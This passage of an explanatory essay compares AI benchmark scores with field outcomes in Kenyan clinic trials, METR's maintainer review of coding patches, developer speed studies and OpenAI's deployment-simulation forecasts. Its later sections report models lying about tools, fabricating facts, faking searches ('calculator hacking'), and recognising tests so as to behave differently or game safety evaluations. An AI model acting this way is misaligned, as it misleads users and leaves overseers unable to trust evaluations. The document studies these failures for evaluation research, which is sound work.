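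The comparison was not quite fair, and Mwaniki and colleagues caution that it does not show that models perform better in practice. The researchers told the models to answer as a professor of primary healthcare, while the doctors wrote by hand as if advising a nurse. The doctors' answers had a median length of 100 words, compared with 377 to 1,015 for the models. A short answer is more likely to omit something, and its length may also have revealed to the raters that a person wrote it. Pairs of raters often disagreed, with agreement ranging from −0.10 to 0.55 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

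The quality study took place in 15 Nairobi clinics run by Penda Health, where clinical officers with three years of training and a one-year internship provide most of the care. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) studied AI Consult, a tool that checks a clinician's notes during a visit. It shows a green mark if it finds no problem, a yellow mark for moderate concerns and a red alert for serious ones. About half of the clinicians had access to it. OpenAI, which makes the underlying model, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

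The study covered 39,849 visits. Physicians reviewed the records of 5,666 of them without knowing which clinicians had the tool. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. But eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the tool's group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. About 60% of patients gave no answer.

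The published figures imply that reviewers found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it. Yet only about 4% of the patients who answered were still unwell. Most people evidently recover from common illnesses even when a reviewer thinks their treatment was wrong, so a large drop in rated errors may produce only a small change in outcomes. Reviewers may also have rated some correct treatments as errors. When two physicians reviewed the same visit, their agreement on whether it contained an error was only 0.22 to 0.29 on the same scale.

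Patients' behavior was not a reliable measure of quality either. Patients who received inappropriate medication were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those who received only appropriate medication (7.9% against 12.3%), possibly because they were satisfied with getting the drugs they wanted. A company that judged quality by how many patients went elsewhere would have rewarded inappropriate prescribing.

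The randomized trial used a more demanding outcome, treatment failure within 14 days. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 patients. The paper lists the model as the May 2025 release of GPT-4o, although enrollment began in April. Treatment failure meant that a patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned higher-level care or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis. Physicians judged each case without knowing which group the patient was in.

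Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77), but the 95% interval ran from 0.55 to 1.08, so the trial didn't show that the tool reduced treatment failure. Documentation did improve in a review of 2,000 visits. The odds that a clinician had recorded an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times as high with the tool, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 1.71 times as high.

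### Why the crude and adjusted results disagree

The raw counts give an odds ratio of (102/4,591) / (94/4,560), or 1.08, which slightly favors working without the tool, while the adjusted figure of 0.77 favors the tool. The two figures probably differ because the groups had different mixes of clinics. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the tool's group and 9% of the others, while the Pipeline clinic supplied 2% and 13%, respectively.

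An invented example with two clinics shows how such an imbalance can reverse a result:

| | Failures with the tool | Failures without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic X | 75 of 2,500 (3.0%) | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) |
| Clinic Y | 20 of 2,500 (0.8%) | 40 of 4,000 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 95 of 5,000 (1.9%) | 80 of 5,000 (1.6%) |

The tool does better in each clinic but looks worse overall, because more of its patients came from clinic X, where failures are common. This is called Simpson's paradox, and it would explain the trial's result if the clinics that supplied more of the tool's patients also had higher failure rates. The trial's statistical model deals with this by comparing patients mainly within clinics. It also allows for differences between clinicians, so one clinician with many failures affects the adjusted result less than the raw one.

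The adjusted result is the better estimate of what the tool did, but it depends more on the statistical model than a simple count does. Agweyu and colleagues found that the estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favored the tool. Their method pulls each clinic's estimate toward the overall average, so these 14 estimates are not independent confirmations of a benefit. The interval for the overall effect ranges from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more, so a large benefit at these clinics is unlikely, but a small benefit, no effect or a very small harm all remain possible.

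### How many patients a rare harm requires

The researchers designed the trial to detect a drop in treatment failures from 2% to 1%, which is a very large effect for a tool that only gives advice. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change from a rate *p*₁ to a rate *p*₂, a trial needs roughly this many patients in each group:

7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The formula divides by the square of the difference between the rates, so halving the difference makes the required trial about four times as large. The formula also assumes that patients' results are independent. Since patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results, the trial's planners multiplied the required number of patients by 1.5.

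Seventeen patients (0.37%) died or were hospitalized without the tool, compared with 14 (0.30%) with it. A trial would need about 80,000 patients to detect a 30% reduction from 0.37%, or 120,000 allowing for clustering. This agrees with simulations that Agweyu and colleagues mention, in which detecting modest changes in such rare events required more than 100,000 patients. Even confirming the reduction in treatment failures they estimated, from about 2% to 1.5%, would take around 32,000 patients with the same allowance.

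The trial was also too small to rule out rare, serious harm caused by the tool. The reviewers found no such event, but by the 3/*n* rule, zero events among 4,693 patients still allows a rate of up to about 1 in 1,600. At that rate, a clinic network with 400,000 visits a year, like Penda, would have about 250 such events a year, though the trial gives no reason to expect that many.

### The model, or the model with its user

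These findings could mean that medical benchmarks fail, or that they correctly measure what a model knows but people wrongly use the scores to predict what will happen when someone consults the model. Adam Mahdi, a co-author of the Oxford study, leans toward the second view in Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*, where he says that AI has the medical knowledge but people struggle to get useful advice from it.

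The Kenyan quality study is good evidence for Mahdi's view, because the clinics kept the same model while changing how people worked with it. In the first month, treatment errors were 4.3% lower with the tool, which could have been chance. Penda then made the software faster, coached clinicians and showed them how often they left red alerts unresolved, and the reduction grew to 12.7%. The instructions to the model also changed during the first month, so coaching may not explain all of the improvement, but no test of GPT-4o on its own could have predicted it.

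A benchmark does not measure whether a clinician sees the model's answer. One infant who died in the study had arrived with vomiting, fever and low oxygen, and the tool produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. A benchmark would have marked that answer correct. But red alerts were not reliably visible at that early stage of the rollout, and Korom and colleagues could not establish whether the clinician saw them.

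Even visible alerts often had little effect. In the randomized trial, physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of those visits and partly in 57.3%. The reviewers considered the clinician's response justified in only 28.4%.

User error explains only part of the poor results in the Oxford experiment. The models alone chose the right level of care only 56.3% of the time, so most of the shortfall on that task was there before any participant was involved. When two participants described a brain hemorrhage in almost the same words, the model's advice was to seek emergency care in one case and to lie down in a dark room in the other. Asking about missing symptoms is also part of a doctor's job, so it should count as part of the model's performance. Exam questions don't test this because they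 supply all the symptoms. A high exam score can therefore be sound evidence of medical knowledge but cover too little of the work to support a claim about advising patients.

A model can also do badly in deployment because its reported accuracy doesn't carry over to another hospital's patients. Hospitals across the United States used a model from the software company Epic to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic had reported that a patient with sepsis would get a higher risk score than a patient without it 76% to 83% of the time. In a 2021 study, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan checked the model on 38,455 hospital stays and found that the figure was 63%, where guessing would give 50%. At the alert level they tested, the model missed two thirds of the sepsis cases, and only about one alert in eight was for a patient who had sepsis. These figures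 compare the model's scores with patients' records, so doctors ignoring alerts can't explain them.

Good advice may also fail to change the outcome, even when a clinician follows it. In the Kenyan trial, treatment failed for only 2% of patients without the tool, so a perfect tool could have prevented at most 20 failures per 1,000 patients. A score for answer quality, however accurate, doesn't measure how many patients would have recovered anyway. To predict a tool's benefit, a clinic also needs to know its own failure rate and roughly how many of those failures better decisions could prevent.

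These results all concern the level of a score, and almost no research has tested whether medical benchmarks rank models in the right order for use with patients. The Kenyan trial used one model and the Oxford experiment used three. Three models can be ranked in only six ways, so a benchmark unrelated to performance with patients would still have a one-in-six chance of matching the true order. A proper test would give many models to comparable groups of people. With 600 answers per model, as in Oxford, the results for two models' users would have to differ by about five percentage points for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

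## Comparing scores with outcomes in software work

Software projects produce a field outcome much faster than clinics do. When someone proposes a change to a project's code, the maintainers responsible for that code read the change and either merge it or ask for revisions. Coding benchmarks usually replace that judgment with unit tests, so researchers can check a score by showing maintainers the code that passed.

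### Four maintainers and 296 patches

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran this check in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, published in March 2026. The study used SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI had stopped reporting two weeks earlier. METR recruited four software maintainers to review 296 patches, or proposed code changes, that five AI models had written for 95 of the benchmark's 500 problems. Two of them maintain the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one maintains the documentation tool Sphinx, and one maintains the testing tool pytest.

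The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, as they normally do, and METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written each one. They accepted each patch or requested changes, and gave their main reason. The decisions were hypothetical because the original programmers had fixed these problems long before.

METR counted every patch that failed the benchmark's tests as one a maintainer would reject. On that basis, the models' test scores averaged 24.2 percentage points above their merge rates (standard error 2.7 points). METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

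### Adjusting for maintainers who reject good code

The 24-point gap already allows for inconsistency among the maintainers. METR mixed the AI patches with 47 human patches that the projects had previously merged, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of the human ones. If good human patches fail this review about a third of the time, some good AI patches probably do too. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 0.68, which turns a raw rate of 34% into an adjusted rate of 50%. The test scores need no adjustment because the human patches all pass the benchmark's tests.

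Without the adjustment the gap is 34.9 points. The two gaps are enough to recover the averages behind them. If *A* is the average test score and *M* the average raw merge rate, then *A* − *M* = 34.9 and *A* − *M*/0.68 = 24.2, which gives approximately:

| | Tests | Maintainers, raw | Maintainers, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all patches accepted | 58% | 23% | 34% |
| Share of test-passing patches rejected | | 60% | 42% |

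METR's "roughly half" therefore lies between the raw and adjusted figures.

Dividing by 0.68 is a special case of the Rogan–Gladen formula. The 68% is an estimate of the maintainers' sensitivity, and the division assumes that their specificity is perfect, meaning that they never accept a patch they should reject. METR had no set of patches known to be bad, so it could not estimate how often that happens. Suppose the maintainers wrongly accepted 10% of the bad patches that had passed the tests. The share of test-passing patches that are truly good would then be

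(0.395 − 0.10) / (0.68 − 0.10) ≈ 51%

instead of 58%, and the gap would grow from 24 points to 28. A correction that uses both error rates would therefore make the models look somewhat worse than METR's adjustment does.

The 68% is based on 47 patches, so its 95% interval runs from 54% to 80%, and METR's standard error doesn't include this uncertainty. The gap would be about 15 points at the lower end and about 29 at the upper end. The maintainers may also have recognized some of the human patches, since these were already part of their projects. If that made them more lenient, the true sensitivity is lower than 68% and the gap is smaller than 24 points.

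The benchmark's tests can also reject good code. METR had maintainers review 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and they found a valid patch for only one problem. The sample was small and not random. At the upper end of METR's interval, maintainers would accept 18% of failing patches, which would reduce the raw gap from 35 points to 27. These uncertainties make 24 points a rough figure, but none is close to large enough to remove the gap.

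### Results by model and reasons for rejection

METR also expressed the results as time horizons. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, where length is the time a person would need to do the task.

| Model | Patches that passed the tests | Time horizon by tests | Time horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (original version) | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
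| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

The tests overstate the time horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best of the five models, by a factor of about six. METR considers the difference in level reliable, but it considers the individual horizons unstable because most of the benchmark's tasks are similar in length and the estimates extrapolate beyond that range.

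GPT-5 had the largest gap between its test score and its adjusted merge rate. The gap averages 24.2 points across all five models and 20.6 points across the four Claude models, which implies about 39 points for GPT-5. That puts GPT-5's adjusted merge rate at only about a quarter, compared with about a third for the average Claude model, even though GPT-5 passed more tests than three of the four. METR found GPT-5's code quality substantially weaker than that of the Claude models.

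Maintainers could reject a patch for poor code quality, for breaking other code, or for failing to fix the intended problem. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* notes that many rejections were for functional errors. The reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than its predecessor, but maintainers also found that more of its passing patches didn't solve the problem. Claude Opus 4's merge rate was barely higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, although many of its rejected patches now failed only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved code quality.

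The maintainers also estimated how close each patch was to being ready to merge. When METR counted every test-passing patch that was more than 80% ready as accepted, the raw gap shrank from 34.9 to 23.8 points. About two thirds of the rejected patches therefore needed more than finishing touches.

### One attempt and four reviewers

METR does not conclude that the models could not write acceptable code. Each model had a single attempt, while a human programmer usually revises after getting comments. Better instructions about a project's conventions might also have prevented some rejections. The 24-point gap measures how much a naive reading of the score overstates the value of a first draft. The gap could be smaller at a company that lets an agent respond to reviews.

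METR asked maintainers not to require new tests in patches, which made the review more lenient than usual. It was also harder, because the automatic checks that normally run on each patch weren't available.

The small number of reviewers matters more. There were only four maintainers across three projects, with one each for Sphinx and pytest. The adjusted gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. The published standard error describes variation between patches, so it gives little indication of what a different maintainer on another project would have decided.

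All five models date from mid-2024 to late 2025, and newer ones have since replaced them. It is unclear whether the gap has grown or shrunk. Merge rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores (standard error 5.5), but without GPT-5 the difference is 4.1 points (standard error 12.1). In scikit-learn, merge rates rose faster than test scores.

### Benchmarks that grade for merging

A benchmark maker can respond to this gap by grading more of what maintainers look for. Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, did so with FrontierCode. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes the first version, released in June with 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. Maintainers of those projects spent more than 40 hours on each task and wrote its grading criteria.

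Some criteria are blockers, meaning that a maintainer would treat failing them as a reason not to merge. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise its score is the weighted share of all criteria that it meets, including minor ones such as readability. Unit tests check behavior, and a language model judges qualities such as whether the code follows the project's conventions. Another check runs the agent's own new tests on the original, faulty code, where they should fail, because tests that pass there can't detect the problem.

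In one task, the agent has to send all of a program's warnings through a single new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly. For now, this prints the same text as sending every line through the function, so a test of the output would pass. A blocker rejects the patch because if someone later changed where the function sends its output, only the first line of the warning would go to the new place.

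Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks from more projects and 43% more blockers. Eight models have scores on both it and the previous version:

| Model | Score on 1.1 (rank) | Score on 2.0 (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% (1st) | 45.5% (1st) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% (2nd) | 42.8% (2nd) |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% (3rd) | 23.9% (6th) |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% (4th) | 28.6% (3rd) |
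| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% (5th) | 26.3% (4th) |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% (6th) | 24.3% (5th) |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% (7th) | 17.7% (8th) |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% (8th) | 19.3% (7th) |

In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported a higher score, 49.1%, for Claude Fable 5.2.

Patches that clear every blocker can still lose points on minor criteria, so a score of 45.5% means that at least 45.5% of the patches cleared every blocker, not that maintainers would merge 45.5% of them. Cognition reports each model at its best-scoring reasoning setting, which raises the scores slightly. Scores also depend heavily on which tasks are included. On the first version, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50.

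Lu and colleagues assert that maintainers would approve any patch that meets their criteria. They support this with checks on the grader. Task authors tested whether it would pass deliberately bad solutions or fail good but unusual ones, and Cognition reports a false-positive rate 81% lower than SWE-Bench Pro's. These checks are good reasons to trust the grades more than those of ordinary unit tests, but they don't compare the grades with real merge decisions, and nobody seems to have published such a comparison since.

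FrontierCode may be stricter than real maintainers. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged, often because Cognition's review found subtle flaws in the merged version. Cognition could measure this strictness by grading the merged changes themselves. If a third of them failed, as in METR's review, the scores would understate how often maintainers accept such code. To check whether FrontierCode is too lenient, Cognition could send passing patches to maintainers who did not help write the criteria.

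### Randomized studies of developer speed

Developers can also use a patch that no maintainer would merge as it stands, if it saves them time. METR measured the effect of AI on developers' time separately. Between February and June 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers listed 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% interval 2% to 39%). The best models at the time could solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified problems unaided.

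The maintainer study suggests part of an explanation. Suppose a programmer needs *h* minutes to write a patch by hand and *r* minutes to prompt an AI model and review its patch, and the patch is usable with probability *m*. If the programmer starts again whenever it isn't, the average time with AI is

*r* + (1 − *m*)*h*

AI saves time only if *m* is greater than *r*/*h*. With *h* = 60 and *r* = 15, a programmer who takes a 58% test score as the chance of a usable patch expects to need about 40 minutes. If the chance is really 23%, the raw merge rate in METR's study, the average is 61 minutes and AI saves no time. Programmers often repair a faulty patch instead of discarding it, so this simple model probably exaggerates the time lost when a patch is rejected. METR says only that the merge rates make the slowdown slightly less surprising.

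A second experiment began in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, report the results:

| | Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second experiment, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
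| Second experiment, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Becker and colleagues consider the second set of results unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably made this worse. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. Suppose a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI halves the time for four of them and makes no difference to the rest. The true saving is 20%. If the developer holds back three of the four tasks that AI speeds up, the measured saving falls to 7%.

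The data contain a hint of this effect. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a speedup of 6% overall but 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, which are the tasks they had most reason to hold back.

Asking people directly gives much larger figures. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR's own staff, who knew that developers in earlier research had overestimated their gains, reported the smallest increases in the value of their work.

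Faster coding does not bring an equal increase in finished software either. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) followed 718 companies that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Coding agents made programmers more productive, but reviews took longer and a larger share of changes needed revision, so only part of the gain reached the companies' output. An agent's test score does not measure the time people spend reviewing its code.

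METR's latest follow-up, a pilot called *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (published November 30, 2026), avoids the problem of held-back tasks by giving every participant the same one. Participants had eight hours to make a program for training AI models run faster, and METR randomly gave them either Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup. Nobody worked without AI, so the pilot compares two models and does not update the 19% slowdown. It also covers a single task whose result is easy to measure, so it resembles a benchmark more than the earlier experiments did.

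### Whether the order survives

A model's merge rate is its test score multiplied by the share of its passing patches that maintainers accept. Two models therefore rank in the same order on both measures unless the lower-scoring one has a high enough acceptance rate to make up the difference. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed the tests on 63 problems and the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 30, so maintainers would have to accept the older model's passing patches more than twice as often to reverse their order. GPT-5 passed on 61 and Claude Opus 4 on 60, so an acceptance rate 2% higher than GPT-5's would be enough to put Claude Opus 4 first.

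METR's baseline adjustment doesn't affect the order, because it divides every model's merge rate by the same 0.68.

The results for individual models fit this reasoning. The Claude models' test scores rank them in order of release, and METR's account of their merge rates is broadly consistent with that order. The two rankings differ most clearly on GPT-5, the only model from another company. This pattern is consistent with the engineer's comparison of benchmark scores to body weight in Hardy and colleagues' interviews, but five models are too few to confirm it.

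FrontierCode gives a similar picture, although it compares two versions of a test rather than a test with a field outcome. Scores fell by 9 to 27 points between versions 1.1 and 2.0, but only 4 of the 28 pairs of models changed places, and the two rankings have a correlation of 0.83. Three of the four reversals involve Cognition's own model, SWE-2, which dropped from third to sixth. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) had presented the model's 50.0% on version 1.1 as within a point of Claude Fable 5.1. The same announcement shows a similar reversal on Terminal-Bench. SWE-2 scored 92.8% on version 2.1, ahead of Fable 5.1, but 27.3% on version 4, where Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%.

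A model can also lead a ranking without being good enough for a job. The research group Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work, not limited to software. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that lead its index of AI capabilities.

A company choosing between two coding agents with similar scores can repeat METR's review on its own code, without telling reviewers which agent wrote each patch. If its reviewers accept around 40% of test-passing patches, the company needs roughly 185 passing patches from each agent to bring the margin of error on the difference in acceptance rates down to ten points, and more to detect a ten-point difference reliably. It needs fewer if both agents work on the same problems and tend to fail on the same ones.

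## Predicting field behaviour by replaying real use

A developer with a large archive of real conversations can use it to forecast how often a new model will misbehave, then check the forecast after release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI tried this on its GPT-5 models, using a method it calls Deployment Simulation, and reports the results.

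### How a replay produces a forecast

Suppose OpenAI has GPT-5.2 in use and wants to know how GPT-5.4 will behave. It draws a random sample of messages that users sent to GPT-5.2, deletes GPT-5.2's reply to each one and everything after it, and has GPT-5.4 write a new reply. An automated audit searches the new replies for previously unseen kinds of misbehavior, and LLM judges with fixed instructions count the known kinds. The share of replies that contain an invented tool result, for example, is the forecast rate for that behavior. After the release, OpenAI runs the same judges on GPT-5.4's real conversations and compares the two rates.

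The random sample doesn't need to be weighted to match the mix of requests in deployment, but that mix dates from the old model, and people may ask a new one for different things. The method replays only one reply per conversation because early attempts to simulate several turns brought no meaningful improvement. It also can't measure losses in communication between a model and its user, like those in the Oxford experiment.

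Williams and colleagues analyzed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 200,000 came from each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and 700,000 from GPT-5.4. Each forecast requires conversations with the previous model, so the four releases give three sets of forecasts. The forecasts cover 20 behaviors. Eleven are kinds of disallowed or sensitive content, such as hate speech, and the other nine are mostly kinds of deception, such as lying about tools. The sample excludes business customers, conversations with attached files, and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models.

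### Predicting the direction of change

The easiest thing to forecast is whether a behavior will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with an existing OpenAI test, a set of hard prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. The hard prompts cover only nine kinds of disallowed content, so three releases give 27 comparisons. In 13 of these, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the 13 (92%), and the hard prompts did so in seven (54%).

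The simulation and the hard prompts disagreed on only five of the 13 cases, and the simulation was right each time. If they were equally good, there would be about a 1 in 16 chance of one or the other being right all five times. Three of the six cases the hard prompts got wrong concerned extremism, where every model passed every prompt, so the test could not detect any change.

A developer can't know before a release which rates will change by a factor of 1.5, so the results for all 27 comparisons matter more. The simulation was right in 20 (74%) and the hard prompts in 16 (59%). In the 14 comparisons with smaller changes, the hard prompts were right in nine and the simulation in eight.

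### Predicting the rate

According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the forecasts had a median error of 1.5 times. If the real rate is 10 per 100,000 replies, an error of this size means a forecast of 15 or 6.7. These are some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies:

| Behavior | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
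|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 21 times too low.

Across the 60 forecasts for three releases, predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Some behaviors are always about a hundred times as common as others, so even a forecast that every rate will stay the same would correlate highly. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the no-change forecast, and both have a median error of about a factor of 1.5.

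The simulation's forecast was closer to the actual rate than the old rate was in 11 of the 20 categories. It was closer in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in three of the other nine. But selecting the categories with large changes favors the simulation, because the old rate is by definition wrong by at least that factor in them. Before release, a developer can identify large changes only from the forecasts. Eight forecasts differed from the old rate by a factor of at least 1.5, and only four of them were closer to the actual rate than the old rate was.

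The simulation predicts the direction of a change better than it predicts rates, partly because the direction test compares one replay with another. If replay makes a behavior look half as common as it really is for both models, the ratio between their rates is still correct.

### Forecasts registered in advance

OpenAI registered its forecasts for GPT-5.4 on March 6, 2026, before the release. After the release, the team made the replay more realistic and registered revised forecasts on April 20, the day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. It later corrected two errors in the figures for the comparison methods. A low *p*-value in this table means that chance alone would rarely favor the simulation so strongly:

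| Forecasts | Closer than the old rate | Closer than the hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| March 6, before release | 11 of 20 (*p* = 0.64) | 7 of 9 (*p* = 0.13) |
| April 20, before seeing outcomes | 12 of 20 (*p* = 0.20) | 8 of 9 (*p* = 0.006) |
| After corrections | 11 of 20 (*p* = 0.66) | 6 of 9 (*p* = 0.047) |

The evidence that the simulation predicts rates better than the hard prompts do is modest, and Williams and colleagues don't treat the final result as confirmatory. There is no evidence that the simulation predicts better than the old rate overall. The statistical test gives common behaviors the most influence, so much better predictions for lying about tools and much worse ones for fabricated facts nearly cancelled out. The calculator-hacking error accounts for most of the remaining difference.

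Most of the largest errors seem fixable. When the team used GPT-5.4 to replay its own past conversations, the model and the requests were the same as in real use, so any difference had to come from the replay setup. With a perfect setup, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The team suspects the replay generated replies through different software from the live product, and has since changed this.

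The real rate also changes over time. For the median behavior, rates varied more over the life of one model than between one model and the next, although updates to the models' instructions may explain some of that variation.

OpenAI considers the method unsuitable for behaviors rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. The search for new kinds of misbehavior has had one success, which is retrospective because the search would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1.

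### When the judge's errors cancel

An LLM judge, GPT-5 Thinking, made the counts behind both the forecast and the real rate. Williams and colleagues reused judges that OpenAI had validated for its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. They acknowledge that the judges may be imperfect, but they don't report how often the judges miss bad replies or flag good ones, or how well they agree with people.

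For a rare behavior with a true rate *r*, a judge that flags a share *h* of the bad replies and a share *f* of the good ones reports a rate of approximately

*hr* + *f*

If the judge misses half of the bad replies but raises no false alarms, *h* is 0.5 and *f* is 0. With 30 bad replies per 100,000 in the replay and 20 in real use, the judge flags 15 and 10. The forecast is 1.5 times the real-use rate whether one compares the true rates or the measured ones, so the judge's misses don't affect the comparison. But users get twice as many bad replies as the developer reports.

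The judge's false alarms don't cancel out when the replay is compared with real use, and they can make the forecast look more accurate than it is. Suppose the judge catches every bad reply but also flags 50 good ones per 100,000 in both settings. If there are 10 bad replies per 100,000 in the replay and 40 in real use, the forecast is four times too low. But the judge flags 60 and 90, so the forecast appears to be only 1.5 times too low.

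The published rates limit how common false alarms can be. The judge for extremism flagged 4.6 of every 100,000 real GPT-5.4 replies, so it can't have raised false alarms more often than that, though all of those flags could be wrong.

A worse problem is that the new model's misbehavior may be harder for the judge to spot. The judge then finds less of it both in the replay and after release, so the developer forecasts an improvement that real use seems to confirm. Comparing the two measurements can't reveal an error they share, so people have to check the judge separately. If 10 in every 100,000 replies are bad, a random sample of 1,000 unflagged replies would probably contain no missed cases, so it works better to mix known bad replies into the ones the judge reviews.

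### Models that recognize a test

A model that can tell it is being tested may behave differently from how it behaves with users. This ability is called evaluation awareness. If a model recognizes a share *e* of test prompts and misbehaves at a rate *t* on those and *u* on the others, the test measures

*et* + (1 − *e*)*u*

If *e* is 99%, *t* is 0.1% and *u* is 2%, the test result is about 0.12%, but users who never make the model suspicious would see 2%. Adding more prompts of the same kind wouldn't fix this difference.

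Williams and colleagues used three measures of GPT-5.2's awareness of being tested. They showed a separate copy of the model a complete conversation and asked whether it was a test. They also searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test (a test of whether it behaves as intended) and, separately, for any reasoning about oversight.

| Source of prompts | Called a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning about oversight |
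|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 100% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-bench (coding) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |

Scheming here means covertly working against the people in charge, and reward hacking means earning a high mark without doing the task as intended. The first column shows only that the model can recognize a test when asked. The model recognized almost every AIME problem as a test but rarely reasoned about oversight while solving one. The 26.8% comes mostly from one large set of prompts about sabotaging safety research, and the monitor found no such statements in eight of the 15 scheming tests.

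The replayed conversations closely resemble real ones on all three measures, which is good evidence that the replay avoids most of the clues that let a model recognise ordinary tests. A reply in an online discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* suggests that tool errors often prompt a model to mention being tested, which would explain why the rates are slightly lower in the replay.

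Evaluation awareness is harder to ignore in newer models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests leading models before release. In one of its tests, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that evaluation awareness in Chinese models rose from near zero almost to US levels within a few months.

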